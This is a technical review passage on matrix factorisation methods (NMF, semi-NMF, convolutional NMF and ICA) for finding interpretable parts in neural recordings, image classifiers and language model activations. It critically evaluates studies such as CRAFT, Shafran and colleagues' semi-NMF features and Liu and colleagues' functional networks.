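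Computer scientists later showed that separability also helps with computation, because an algorithm can efficiently find a separable factorisation if one exists, even with some noise in the data. In the second example above, assuming that each part has a unit of its own selects the true parts, whereas assuming that each part has an *input* of its own selects the false ones. The data fit both assumptions, so the researcher has to justify the choice on other grounds. For a trained network, the first assumption requires units that respond to only one part, and polysemantic units make that doubtful.

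### Choosing the number of parts

The researcher must also choose the number of parts. Adding a column to W never raises the smallest achievable error, so the researcher can't choose the number by error alone. With NMF, going from five parts to six can also change all of the parts, whereas PCA keeps the same first five components.

One option is to charge for each extra part. Carbonero, Noueihed and colleagues, in *Nonnegative matrix factorization for analyzing state dependent neuronal network dynamics*, use a version of the Akaike information criterion, which for k parts, n neurons and t time points is

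AIC = 2[SS/(2σ²) + k(n + t)]

where SS is the squared error and σ² the estimated variance of the data. They choose the k with the lowest value. A new part must therefore reduce SS/σ² by more than 2(n + t) to be worth including. That is a poor bargain for rare features. A part that occurs in one input out of ten thousand pays for an amount in every input but reduces the error in only a few, and collecting more data raises the cost along with the benefit.

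Another option is to look for stability. Mackevicius, Bahle and colleagues, in *Unsupervised discovery of temporal sequences in high-dimensional datasets, with applications to neuroscience*, run the factorisation many times for each number of parts K and compare every pair of runs. If Cⱼₖ is the correlation between part j of one run and part k of the other, their measure of disagreement is

diss = (1/2K)(2K − Σⱼ maxₖ Cⱼₖ − Σₖ maxⱼ Cⱼₖ)

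The disagreement between two runs is zero when each part has a perfect match in the other run. In simulated data with three patterns, the average disagreement was often lowest at K = 3. However, ordinary NMF with a single part nearly always finds the same part in every run, so a minimum at K = 1 is weak evidence that the data has only one pattern. Stable parts can also be wrong, for instance if every run uses the same misleading set of inputs.

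Mackevicius and colleagues also test how well a factorisation predicts data it was not fitted to. They hide 5% or 10% of the entries of A, fit W and H to the rest, and measure the error on the hidden entries. Hiding scattered entries is better than hiding whole columns, because the algorithm needs some of an input's activity to work out its amounts. In some of their simulations the prediction error had a clear minimum at the right number of parts, but in others it had only a kink or a plateau.

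### Do trained networks meet the assumptions?

NMF works directly on the activations of a ReLU layer, which are never negative, but not on those of most current language models. Negative values in these models are not always small, because many MLP layers multiply each activation by a second signal, called a gate, that can have either sign.

A researcher could set the negative values to zero, but that discards whatever they contributed to the output. Adding a constant to the whole table keeps the information but removes the zeros, which identified the parts in the first worked example. Giving each unit two rows, one for positive activations and one for the size of negative ones, avoids both problems but treats the two rows as unrelated.

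Squared error gives the most weight to large numbers, so a few very active units can determine the parts. Mackevicius and colleagues had this problem with neurons whose signals had larger peaks than others, so they rescaled each neuron's signal before the analysis. They advise dividing by a measure of each neuron's activity rather than subtracting its mean, which would introduce negative values.

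The assumption that there are few parts is harder to work around. Carbonero and colleagues state that methods like theirs need far fewer components than neurons, and they expect blurred results from data with hundreds of underlying causes. Superposition would break this assumption, and using more parts in NMF would not help, because once there are as many parts as units, each unit can be its own part. W is then the identity matrix and H equals A, with no error. A sparse autoencoder can usefully have more parts than units only because it also penalises the amounts.

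### Allowing negative entries in the parts

*Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) handles negative data with semi-NMF, which allows numbers of either sign in A and W and requires only the amounts in H to be nonnegative. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) uses semi-NMF on the MLP activations of language models.

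With H fixed, W has no constraint left, so the best W is the solution of an ordinary least-squares problem. H still needs a multiplicative update:

W ← AHᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹

H ← H × √[((WᵀA)⁺ + (WᵀW)⁻H) / ((WᵀA)⁻ + (WᵀW)⁺H)]

M⁺ contains the positive entries of M, and M⁻ contains the absolute values of its negative entries, with zeros elsewhere in both. Separating the terms by sign keeps the numerator and denominator nonnegative, so H stays nonnegative too. If the matrices have no negative entries, the update for H is Lee and Seung's with a square root around the ratio, which makes each step smaller.

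Semi-NMF is also close to k-means. If each input had one amount equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, the parts would be cluster averages, as in k-means. Semi-NMF instead lets an input belong to several clusters, to different degrees.

If only the amounts must be nonnegative, parts no longer only add. Two of them can cancel in a particular unit, much as in PCA, so a strongly weighted unit may end up with no activation. Donoho and Stodden show that there are also always infinitely many factorisations in this case, because any cone fits inside a wider one.

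The first worked example, which had only one solution under NMF, now has others. For instance, the parts (2, 1, 0, 0) and (−2, −1, 1, 3), with amounts (1, 1, 3, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), give exactly the same A. But the second part now seems to suppress units 1 and 2, and input 2 now contains some of part 1, when originally it contained none. A researcher who took this result literally would report an inhibitory relationship that was not in the original parts.

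Shafran and colleagues use another restriction. They keep a chosen percentage of the entries in each part, selecting the largest, and set the rest to zero. In the example, a preference for sparse parts would favour the original pair, which has four nonzero entries, over the new pair, which has six. This preference helps only if the network's real patterns are sparse across units.

### Recovering known structure in neural data

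Carbonero and colleagues tested how well NMF works on simulated recordings for which the correct answer was known. The recordings imitated calcium imaging, in which neurons light up as they fire. The team compared NMF with PCA; independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent signals; and UMAP, a nonlinear method mainly used to draw complex data in two or three dimensions.

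Their first type of network had 100 neurons in five separate groups of 20. A spike in one neuron set off all the others in its group. Over 256 random versions, NMF always assigned each group to its own component. PCA averaged about 86% accuracy, ICA 64% and UMAP 62%. In the second type, five random processes drove 150 neurons with varying strength, so each neuron's signal was a mixture. NMF again matched every process to a component in all 256 versions, and the other methods did worse. In one version they examined closely, the neurons' weights in the components had a correlation of 0.84 with the true connection strengths. The Akaike criterion was lowest at five components for both types.

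These results are strong, but the simulations suited NMF. A few sources added up to nonnegative signals, and most connections in the second type of simulation were weak, which leaves the near-zero values that help make the parts identifiable. ICA also did badly on five independent groups, which is odd because they fit its main assumption, so the ranking may partly reflect how Carbonero and colleagues applied and scored the methods. For example, one of their measures rewards a component whose weights for one group are clearly higher than all its other weights, which NMF tends to produce.

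They then analysed recordings from 36 awake mice, where nobody knew the true components. They considered only one comparison objective, the share of variance explained, and reported a slightly but consistently higher share for NMF than for PCA. The two figures are not comparable, because they calculated NMF's from its squared error and PCA's from the relative size of its singular values. NMF can't have fitted the data better, since by a standard theorem no product of two tables with k components has a smaller squared error than the one PCA is based on. The case for NMF therefore rests on the simulations. The number of components chosen for each mouse rose with the number of neurons recorded (a correlation of 0.66), so it probably depends on the recording as well as the brain. The dissertation *Decoding computational neuroscience* (2025) extends this work with a software toolbox for NMF and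 related methods. The toolbox reproduced known physiological trends in recordings of *C. elegans* and of mice under different depths of anaesthesia.

### Patterns that unfold over time

Ordinary NMF ignores the order of the columns. If the columns of A are moments in time, shuffling them shuffles H and leaves the parts unchanged. Ten neurons that always fire one after another would need ten parts, and nothing in W would show that they form a sequence. Convolutional NMF solves this by making each part a short film instead of a snapshot, with its own pattern across the neurons at each of L time lags:

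Aₙₜ ≈ Σₖ Σₗ Wₙₖₗ Hₖ,ₜ₋ₗ

The amount Hₖ,ₜ says how strongly sequence k starts at time t. With a single lag, this is ordinary NMF.

The extra flexibility creates new ambiguities, because two parts can split one sequence between them, with each representing half of it or only some of its occurrences. Mackevicius and colleagues developed a toolbox, seqNMF, that adds a penalty for this. It measures how well every part matches the data at each moment, and the penalty grows if a different part is active around the same time. Parts that could explain the same event therefore compete, and redundant ones fade to zero. In a simulation with three true sequences and room for 20 parts, the penalised version found three. Without the penalty, all 20 parts tested as statistically significant. The method still worked when each neuron was missing from half of a sequence's occurrences, but random shifts in the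 neurons' timing blurred the recovered sequences.

Even with the penalty, some activity can be split in more than one way. Suppose one group of neurons sometimes fires alone and sometimes together with a second group. The parts could be the two groups, or they could be the two kinds of event, the first group firing alone and both firing together. The second worked example involved the same choice, where the true parts were separate groups of units and the false ones were whole inputs. Mackevicius and colleagues consider both descriptions legitimate, the first for grouping neurons and the second for relating activity to behaviour. Researchers can favour the first by penalising overlap between the parts, or the second by penalising overlap between their amounts.

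The best test on real data used recordings from the hippocampus of two rats that had learned to alternate between left and right turns in a maze and ran on a wheel between turns. Earlier researchers had found firing sequences by aligning many runs to the rat's behaviour and averaging them. seqNMF used no information about behaviour and found one sequence in the first rat and three in the second: one before left turns, one before right turns, and one as the animal left the wheel and ran up the stem of the maze. The sequences accounted for about 41% of the signal's power in the first rat and 53% in the second.

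Mackevicius and colleagues also applied the method to a songbird that had grown up without hearing an adult sing. Such birds sing so irregularly that researchers can hardly average over repetitions, which meant there was no earlier result to check against. Most runs produced three sequences. Two of them sometimes occurred together, which is highly unusual in birds raised normally. When they did, the bird sang a longer version of the syllable.

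## Does nonnegative matrix factorisation find useful features in trained models?

Carbonero and colleagues could check NMF's parts against the groups of neurons they had built into their simulations. Trained networks have no built-in groups to check against, so researchers who factorise their activations need other tests. With image classifiers, they have tested whether the parts help people predict what the network will do. With language models, they mostly test whether a part responds to a concept that someone can name, and whether amplifying the part makes the model write about that concept.

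### Concepts in image classifiers

For years, the usual explanation of an image classifier's decision was a heatmap of the pixels that influenced it most. A heatmap shows where these pixels are but not what the network recognised there. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a standard classifier labels "shovel". The heatmap doesn't explain the mistake, but the paper's method, which uses NMF, points to two concepts, dirt and ski pants. Both are common in pictures of shovels, which often show people clearing snow from a driveway.

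Earlier methods for finding such concepts had drawbacks. One required people to choose the concepts in advance and collect labelled pictures of each. Another, ACE, cut images into segments and clustered their activations, so each segment could belong to only one concept. ACE also filled the space around each segment with a constant value, which could itself affect the activations. A third method used matrix factorisation but kept track of position, so grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom came out as different concepts.

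CRAFT starts with all the images that the network assigns to one class, correctly or not. Fel and colleagues include the errors because they want to explain the network rather than the labels, and using only correctly classified images could hide the network's biases. They cut each image into crops and enlarge the crops to full size. Many modern classifiers were trained on crops, so these are less unusual inputs than segments surrounded by a constant colour. The network processes every crop up to a chosen layer, and CRAFT averages the activations over all positions in the crop, which discards where in the crop a feature appears. NMF then splits the resulting table into parts and the amount of each part in each crop. For a new image, the parts stay fixed and only the amounts have to be found, which is an easy, convex problem.

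A person names each part by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. For the class "chain saw", the six parts seem to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The last four are not parts of a chain saw, which suggests that the classifier may rely partly on the people and places that usually appear with the tool.

The choice of layer strongly affects the result. A classifier's last layers have to bring all the images of a class together, which blends concepts that were separate in earlier layers. If a part makes no sense, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorise their activations at an earlier layer. In their experiments, people found the resulting sub-concepts more coherent than the original concept. Every part has a top 10% of crops, so this method can split any part, and someone still has to decide which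 parts need splitting and when to stop.

### Do the concepts matter to the network?

People may recognise a concept that the network does not use. An earlier method measured a concept's importance by the derivative of the output with respect to it, but derivatives in large networks are noisy and only describe very small changes. Fel and colleagues use total Sobol indices instead, which come from a field called sensitivity analysis. The idea is to multiply the amount of each concept by a random factor mᵢ, rebuild the activations from the altered amounts, run the rest of the network and see how much its output Y varies. The index of concept i is

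Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all factors except mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

A factor's index is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when all the other factors are held fixed. Suppose an output is 1 if both the blade and the tree trunk are present and 0 otherwise, and each factor is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output's variance is 3/16. Varying the blade gives a variance of 1/4 when the trunk is present and 0 when it is absent, which averages to 1/8. Dividing this by 3/16 gives the blade an index of 2/3, and the trunk has the same index. The two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the factors. By contrast, the derivative for an image with no trunk would give the blade an importance of zero.

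This ranking rests on an intervention, since it comes from changing the amounts and observing the output. However, the rebuilt activations lack whatever NMF failed to fit, so a concept missing from the parts can't appear in the ranking. Changing the amounts at random can also produce combinations of concepts that no real photograph contains.

Fel and colleagues then tested the explanations on people, using a protocol from earlier research. Participants studied a few images along with the network's predictions and the explanations, then predicted the network's answers for new images. CRAFT significantly improved people's predictions in two of the three scenarios. This is a fairly demanding test, because a merely appealing explanation would not improve predictions, and heatmaps had failed or barely helped in several such studies. But participants saw the combined output of crops, factorisation,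 importance scores and concept maps, so the result supports the whole package and is little evidence on whether another factorisation would have done worse. Fel and colleagues chose NMF because it is fast and because people in earlier studies had found its concepts meaningful.

More recently, *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) uses CRAFT's factorisation step to find parts, freezes them, and represents each image as a graph with the parts as nodes. A second network then classifies the graph. Explanations in terms of the parts therefore describe the second network's input, and they explain less about the original network, which only supplies the activations.

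### From images to language models

NMF suits image classifiers fairly well. Many use ReLU, so their activations are never negative, and a researcher who studies one class at a time can expect only a few concepts. Language models usually offer neither advantage. In 2021, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun made one of the first attempts to factorise a language model's activations, using vectors from the residual stream of BERT, an early transformer. Olshausen had helped to develop sparse coding in neuroscience. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes their method as similar to semi-NMF.

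The most detailed study so far is Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, the same study as *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* under a different title. It covers three language models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Shafran and colleagues chose the MLP layers because of how these layers write to the residual stream. Each unit i has a fixed output vector vᵢ, and the layer adds the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the unit's activation aᵢ:

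MLP output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

If an NMF feature gives unit i the weight wᵢ, its effect on the residual stream is f = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the vector that unit i adds to the stream when active. Each NMF feature is therefore both a group of units and a direction that later layers can use. Most SAEs learn their directions from the residual stream or from an MLP layer's output, so their features do not come with a list of the units that produce them.

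Shafran and colleagues used a tiny data set of 200 sentences. They drew 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of model features, and had the language model GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. The activation matrix had one column per token, so it probably had a few thousand columns. They extracted 100, 200, 300 or 400 features per layer. In the two larger models, they kept only the 1% of each feature's weights with the largest absolute values, or about 143 of the 14,336 in one of Llama's MLP layers. In GPT-2 Small, which has fewer units, they kept 5%.

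### Can the features detect a concept?

To label a feature, GPT-4o-mini received the tokens where the feature was strongest, along with the surrounding words, and described what they had in common. For example, one feature at Llama's first layer responded to the word "resonate" and its variants, and another at layer 23 responded to passages about historical documents.

The detection test asks whether a feature responds to new text that fits its label. For each label, a language model wrote five sentences that express the concept and five that don't. Shafran and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the feature and the activations at every token, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. They kept the highest value in each sentence and averaged these over the five sentences of each kind. The score is the logarithm of the ratio:

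S = log(average for concept sentences / average for neutral sentences)

More than 75% of the semi-NMF features had a positive score in most of the layers tested. With 100 features, the average score in Llama was 2.99 at layer 0, 1.67 at layer 6, 0.81 at layer 12, 2.35 at layer 18, 1.89 at layer 25 and 0.48 at layer 31. If the scores use the natural logarithm, typical similarity was about 20 times as high for concept sentences as for neutral ones at the first layer, but only 1.6 times as high at the last. Shafran and colleagues suggest that early activations are easier to separate because they have passed through fewer attention layers and so mix fewer concepts. Another reason may be that it is easy to write test sentences for a feature that represents a single word, such as "resonate".

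A ratio also doesn't reflect the size of the response, so a feature with similarities of 0.06 and 0.02 scores the same as one with 0.6 and 0.2, although the first barely matches the activations in either case.

Semi-NMF did about as well as large public SAEs, sometimes better, and it did better than small SAEs trained on the same 200 sentences. Its labels may explain some of this. Shafran and colleagues note that the table of amounts links each feature directly to the text that produced it, which makes the feature easier to describe. The public SAEs' labels appear to come from Neuronpedia's own procedure, and a poorly labelled feature will fail the test even if it represents something clear.

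Using more features generally raised the scores, but lowered them at layer 12 of Gemma. Shafran and colleagues suspect that the number of features exceeded the number of meaningful concepts in that layer. The data set, which was built around 20 concepts, might also have contained too few for the extra features to represent.

### Does amplifying a feature change the output?

For the steering test, Shafran and colleagues gave a model the opening "I think that" and amplified one feature while the model continued the sentence. They adjusted the strength until the model's next-token probabilities had shifted from normal by a target amount, and they used seven targets. This makes features from different methods comparable even if their vectors have very different lengths. They also steered in the opposite direction, since a feature may suppress a concept. They generated eight continuations for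 each of the 14 settings, or 112 per feature. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly the text expressed the feature's concept and how fluent it was, and a single score combined the two ratings.

The average combined scores for semi-NMF in Llama, with 100 features per layer, were:

| Starting values | Weights kept | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
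| From singular value decomposition | 1% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| From k-means | 1% | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Random | 5% | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Random | 10% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Steering at early layers did badly mainly because it damaged the model's fluency, though the concept often still appeared in the output. Features also varied widely in how well they steered. With random starting values and 1% of the weights, the standard deviation at layer 8 was 0.32, larger than the average of 0.27, so a minority of features must have steered much better than the rest.

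The table suggests that the starting values have little effect on the average score. Different starts may still have found different features, because semi-NMF's solutions are not unique. Comparing features between runs, as Mackevicius and colleagues did for firing sequences, would show whether they did. Earlier work found the same weakness in SAEs, which can learn different features when trained twice on the same data.

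Sparser features steered better at every layer. Shafran and colleagues say that keeping 1% of the weights was also best for detection, but keeping 10% gave the highest average detection score at four of the six layers. All the differences in detection scores were small compared with the variation between features.

In Shafran and colleagues' comparison, semi-NMF beat the SAEs at every layer tested, in both Llama and Gemma. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that starts from a known concept. For each concept, they subtracted the average activity for 72 neutral sentences from the average for 72 sentences that express the concept. The difference also includes anything else the concept sentences have in common. They think this is why difference-in-means did poorly in early layers, where activations still depend heavily on individual words.

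### How fair was the comparison?

GPT-4o-mini wrote the training sentences, described the features and rated the steered text. If its descriptions tend to be vague and its ratings generous, a method could score well without finding anything precise. Shafran and colleagues compared its ratings with people's ratings on 50 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8. This is good evidence that the ratings are reasonable, but it does not test the descriptions, because a person can agree that a text is about "history" without knowing whether "history" was the best name for the feature.

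The labels for later layers raise a further problem. Shafran and colleagues calculated which tokens a feature's direction makes more or less likely, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the description from those tokens instead of from the text that activates the feature. The steering test then checked whether amplifying the feature produces text that fits the description. Near the end of the model, little computation remains that could change the feature's effect on the output, so the label already partly predicts the test result. A high score at layer 31 still shows that a feature has a coherent effect on the output, but it is little evidence of which inputs activate the feature.

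Each feature's score is also its best across 14 settings, which gives a useless feature 14 chances to look good by luck. If it had a 5% chance of looking good at each setting, independently of the others, it would have a 51% chance of looking good at least once. Trying the opposite direction as well is somewhat odd for semi-NMF, because the amounts are never negative and so the factorisation never uses a feature in reverse. If the reversed feature promotes a concept, the feature as it occurs in the model presumably suppresses it.

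Neither problem obviously favours semi-NMF, since every method used the same kinds of label and the same choice of settings. Both problems make it hard to say how good the features are in absolute terms, but they affect the ranking of the methods less.

The choice of SAEs for comparison matters more for the ranking. The public SAEs had learned many more features from different and much broader text, and Shafran and colleagues tested 100 of them chosen at random. Such a sample can easily include features for punctuation or obscure fragments of text, which are hard to describe and useless for steering. The semi-NMF features, by contrast, came from sentences written to display clear concepts.

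To deal with this, Shafran and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the same sentences and the same MLP activations, with 100 features each. They trained 252 SAEs, covering two designs, three learning rates and three levels of sparsity at each of 14 layers, and chose among 2,520 saved versions. Semi-NMF outperformed these SAEs too, and the matched comparison largely answers the objections about different data, different numbers of features and random sampling.

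A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on 200 sentences is a weak baseline. Shafran and colleagues report that training was unstable and that stronger pressure for sparsity left many features that never became active. For Gemma, they had to ignore sparsity when choosing the best version. They acknowledge that small SAEs might do better with more tuning. So semi-NMF has outperformed large SAEs trained on other data and small SAEs trained in unfavourable conditions. These results don't show how the methods would compare if both had plenty of data and thousands of features.

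The study also leaves out PCA and ICA because earlier work found they did worse than SAEs. According to Barez and colleagues, PCA did do worse than most methods in a recent benchmark, but a 2026 study found that ICA can match SAEs if the implementation suits the data. Without these methods in the comparison, it is hard to know how much of semi-NMF's success comes from its nonnegative amounts. Some of it might come from sparsity or from working on MLP activations.

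### Units that related concepts share

Because every semi-NMF feature is a list of weighted units, researchers can look for units that appear in several features. Shafran and colleagues did this for the days of the week, using 200 sentences about units of time. The features for the seven days shared a core set of units. Saturday and Sunday shared more units with each other than with the other days, and each day also had some units of its own. The day features overlapped little with randomly chosen features.

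They tested this in GPT-2 Large by amplifying each group of units separately and measuring the change in the logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the units specific to one day raised the logit of that day's name by between 0.5 (Tuesday) and 4.5 (Thursday), and lowered the logits of the other day names in 40 of 42 cases. The exceptions were Thursday's units, which also raised the logit of "Wednesday", and Saturday's, which also raised that of "Sunday".

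The factorisation could not have established this result without the intervention. Weekdays are nested, like Python and code, so the same activations would fit either a general part for "day" plus a small part for each day, or seven larger parts that each contain the general pattern. Semi-NMF happened to return the larger parts, and comparing them revealed the core they share. Amplifying the core and the individual units separately showed that they have different effects, however one divides them into features.

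However, the results table includes only the names of days. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change a model's probabilities, so the core's effect is specific to days only if the logits of other words rose less. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen units would also have helped.

Shafran and colleagues looked for larger hierarchies by factorising the features themselves, first into 200 broader features, then 100, then 50. In one example, features for individual days merged into broader ones for the middle and end of the week, and then into one for days in general. SAEs show the reverse pattern, known as feature splitting, in which one feature of a small SAE corresponds to several in a larger one. Shafran and colleagues interpret splitting as a sign that models build specific concepts from shared units, and not necessarily as a side effect of how SAEs learn.

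They chose their examples by hand, but also ran a systematic test. From 873 sentences about objects and their parts, such as cars and tires, they extracted 500 features and merged them into 200. They then amplified each broad feature and each of its narrower components, and recorded the tokens whose logits rose most.

| Model | Broad features tested | Share of the narrower features' tokens that the broad feature also promoted | Same share for random pairings |
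|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 46% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67 | 37% | 0% |

The narrower features promoted almost entirely different tokens from one another, so the overlap did not come from just one of them. Shafran and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the hierarchy comes from the model rather than the method. But the method builds a broad feature as roughly a weighted sum of narrower ones. Adding a sum of directions tends to promote many of the tokens that the separate directions promote, even if the model doesn't use the combination. Random pairings don't control for this. A fairer baseline would be the sum of several unrelated features, tested against those same features.

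### What would happen at a larger scale?

Steering shows that adding a feature can produce a concept, but not that the model normally needs the feature to produce it. Shafran and colleagues did not remove features to test whether it does. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses their method to erase a model's knowledge of a chosen concept. It factorises the MLP activations at each layer separately, identifies the features specific to the concept and edits the MLP weights to delete them. It also edits the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model, so measuring how much the semi-NMF features contribute would require comparing the full method with the embedding edits alone.

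Finding a model's full range of concepts is a different problem from finding the concepts in a few hundred sentences on a few topics. Shafran and colleagues used at most 500 features and say that using thousands would need further engineering. One obstacle is memory. Semi-NMF stores an amount for every feature in every token it is fitted to, so 16,000 features and 400,000 tokens would need 6.4 billion numbers, or about 26 gigabytes at four bytes each. An SAE can discard each batch of text after training on it, because its encoder recalculates the amounts whenever they are needed.

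*DUNE* (2026), which proposes a way to separate the concepts mixed together in polysemantic units, ran into this limit when it used semi-NMF as a baseline. The table of amounts had to fit into a graphics card's memory, so *DUNE* applied semi-NMF to only 400,000 tokens, though this was still far more text than Shafran and colleagues used. *DUNE* also used eight times as many features as the activations have dimensions. With that many features, semi-NMF needs a penalty on the amounts, as an SAE does. The penalty *DUNE* added makes the objectives of semi-NMF and an SAE almost identical.

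The main remaining difference is how each method finds the amounts. An SAE computes them in one step with its encoder, whereas semi-NMF searches for the best amounts for each token. For a given set of features, the search does at least as well as the encoder on this objective if it runs to the end, but it takes much longer. Barez and colleagues describe the same trade-off for older dictionary learning methods, which sometimes find better features than SAEs but are slow to apply to new text. At a large scale, comparing semi-NMF with SAEs would therefore mostly test the encoder. The small study's distinctive choices, such as using fewer parts than units and keeping only 1% of each part's weights, would need separate tests.

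Barez and colleagues conclude in their survey that semi-NMF is competitive with SAEs in small evaluations, but that systematic large-scale comparisons "remain limited". Shafran and Geva co-wrote the survey, so it is not an independent assessment. In the abstract of their own paper, they make the stronger claim that semi-NMF outperforms SAEs at steering, but the survey's more cautious conclusion fits the evidence better. Semi-NMF looks like a good choice for someone who has a few hundred sentences on a topic and wants to know which units respond to it, since the method needs little data and identifies the units directly. There is not yet a good reason to expect it to replace SAEs for cataloguing everything that a model represents.

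## Do language models contain functional networks like those seen in brain scans?

Functional MRI tracks neural activity indirectly, by measuring changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Activity in some regions rises and falls together, even when they are far apart, and neuroscientists call such a set of regions a functional network. The best known is the default mode network, which is active when people rest. Researchers often find these networks with independent component analysis (ICA), and since 2025 a group led from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an has applied it to language models.

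### How ICA separates mixed signals

ICA assumes that the data X are a mixture of unknown sources:

X = AS

Here S contains the sources, and the mixing matrix A gives the amount of each source in each measurement. As with NMF, many pairs of A and S give the same X. NMF narrows the choice by forbidding negative numbers, while ICA looks for sources that are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others.

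The first step is whitening, which centres the data, removes all correlations and rescales every direction to a variance of 1. The next step is to find the right rotation. Suppose two independent sources each take the values 1 and −1 with equal probability. Their four combinations form the corners of a square, and the whitened data form the same square at an unknown angle. Variance is 1 in every direction, so it doesn't identify the angle, but the shape of the distribution depends on the direction. Along a source, the values are 1 and −1, while along a diagonal, where the sources are mixed equally, they are −1.41, 0 and 1.41, with 0 half the time, which is closer to a Gaussian (a bell curve). The average fourth power is 1 along a source and 2 along a diagonal, compared with 3 for a Gaussian of the same variance.

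Mixtures generally look more Gaussian than their ingredients, so ICA searches for the least Gaussian directions. FastICA, a popular algorithm, starts with a random direction w and repeats the update

w ← E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w

where z is the whitened data, E is the average over all data points and g is a nonlinear function such as the hyperbolic tangent. After each update it rescales w to length 1.

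ICA therefore assumes that the sources mix linearly, that they are independent, and that at most one of them is Gaussian. Two Gaussian sources would form a round cloud after whitening, which looks the same at every angle, so ICA could not separate them. A single Gaussian source is not a problem, because it is what remains once ICA has found the others. Even when all three assumptions hold, ICA cannot determine the order, sign or scale of the sources.

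Spatial ICA, the usual form for brain scans, looks for mutually independent maps across voxels rather than independent time courses. Group ICA stacks several people's recordings into one table before the analysis, so everyone shares a single set of networks.

Language models only partly meet ICA's assumptions. Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, but the units that compute those outputs are nonlinear. The assumption of independence is doubtful for nested concepts such as Python and code, which are also a problem for NMF. ICA still returns as many components as the researcher requests, so extracting ten networks from a model is not in itself evidence that it contains ten.

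### Do the same networks recur?

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) treated tokens as moments in time and MLP outputs as voxels. They studied GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B using news, encyclopedia articles, maths problems and code. Their "neurons" are the numbers that each MLP layer adds to the residual stream. GPT-2 has 768 of these per layer and 9,216 in total. Shafran and colleagues had instead factorised the larger set of units inside the MLP layer.

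For each model, Liu and colleagues ran group ICA on 100 samples from each data set and obtained ten networks, which they used as templates. They then analysed another 100 samples one at a time and compared the resulting networks with the templates. Their measure of similarity was the number of units in both networks divided by the number in either. Anything above 0.2 counted as a match, because such pairs looked reasonably similar to the eye. Two networks of 50 units each need 17 in common to pass. Adding up the matches for all ten templates gives these totals:

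| Model | News | Encyclopedia | Maths | Code | Templates with at least one match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 294 | 743 | 658 | 1,021 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 178 | 173 | 111 | 186 | 9 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 5 |

If each sample was split into ten networks, there were 1,000 networks for each kind of text. Code had 1,021 matches, so in that case some networks matched more than one template, and GPT-2's templates must overlap.

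Qwen's results look most like the hoped-for pattern. One template matched between 55 and 73 networks in every kind of text, and another matched 64 networks in code and none elsewhere. These could be a general and a specialised network, respectively, but the difference could also reflect something as simple as the indentation and brackets in code. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing code without its usual formatting, or ordinary text with it.

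In ChatGLM3, only 19 of about 4,000 networks matched a template. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, rather than concluding that they have fewer functional networks. Splitting a short text into only ten components would then be too coarse to recover the template networks. But the templates also came from a split into ten components, so it isn't obvious why they should be any finer than ChatGLM3's components.

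Alternatively, ChatGLM3's templates may be unstable, so that another 100 samples would have produced a different ten. A later paper by the same group gives this some support, noting that a unit's membership of a network can vary with the text samples. The experiment also can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between the three unrelated models.

Further tests could distinguish the two explanations. If the templates are unstable, templates from separate samples of the same kind of text should disagree, and perhaps so should templates from two runs on the same samples with different random starts. If functions are divided more finely, the templates should be stable, matches should become more common with longer texts and more components, and many of the small networks should lie inside a template. The present measure can't detect this last pattern, because a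 network wholly inside a template six times its size scores only 0.17. Dividing the overlap by the size of the smaller network would solve that problem. Repeating these tests on several sizes of Qwen would show whether model size is the cause. For now, the evidence for recurring networks is decent in GPT-2, limited to a few templates in Qwen and close to absent in ChatGLM3.

### What happens when the networks are silenced?

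Liu and colleagues also ablated the networks by masking all the units in one network at a time. After training to sort news articles by topic, GPT-2 was 86.1% accurate without masking. Masking lowered accuracy to between 57% and 71% for four of the ten networks, but accuracy stayed at 83.9% or above for the other six. The networks had between 15 and 72 units, but size doesn't explain the difference. Masking one 15-unit network reduced accuracy to 67.5%, while masking another reduced it only to 84.8%, and masking the largest network also had little effect.

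The four harmful networks may not be independent findings. The sizes of the ten networks add up to 366 units, but when Liu and colleagues later kept only the units in ten networks for the same task, just 86 remained. If these were the same ten networks, they share most of their units, and a few shared units could have caused all four drops.

The random masks used for comparison covered 15% of GPT-2's units, whereas the ten networks together covered less than 2%.

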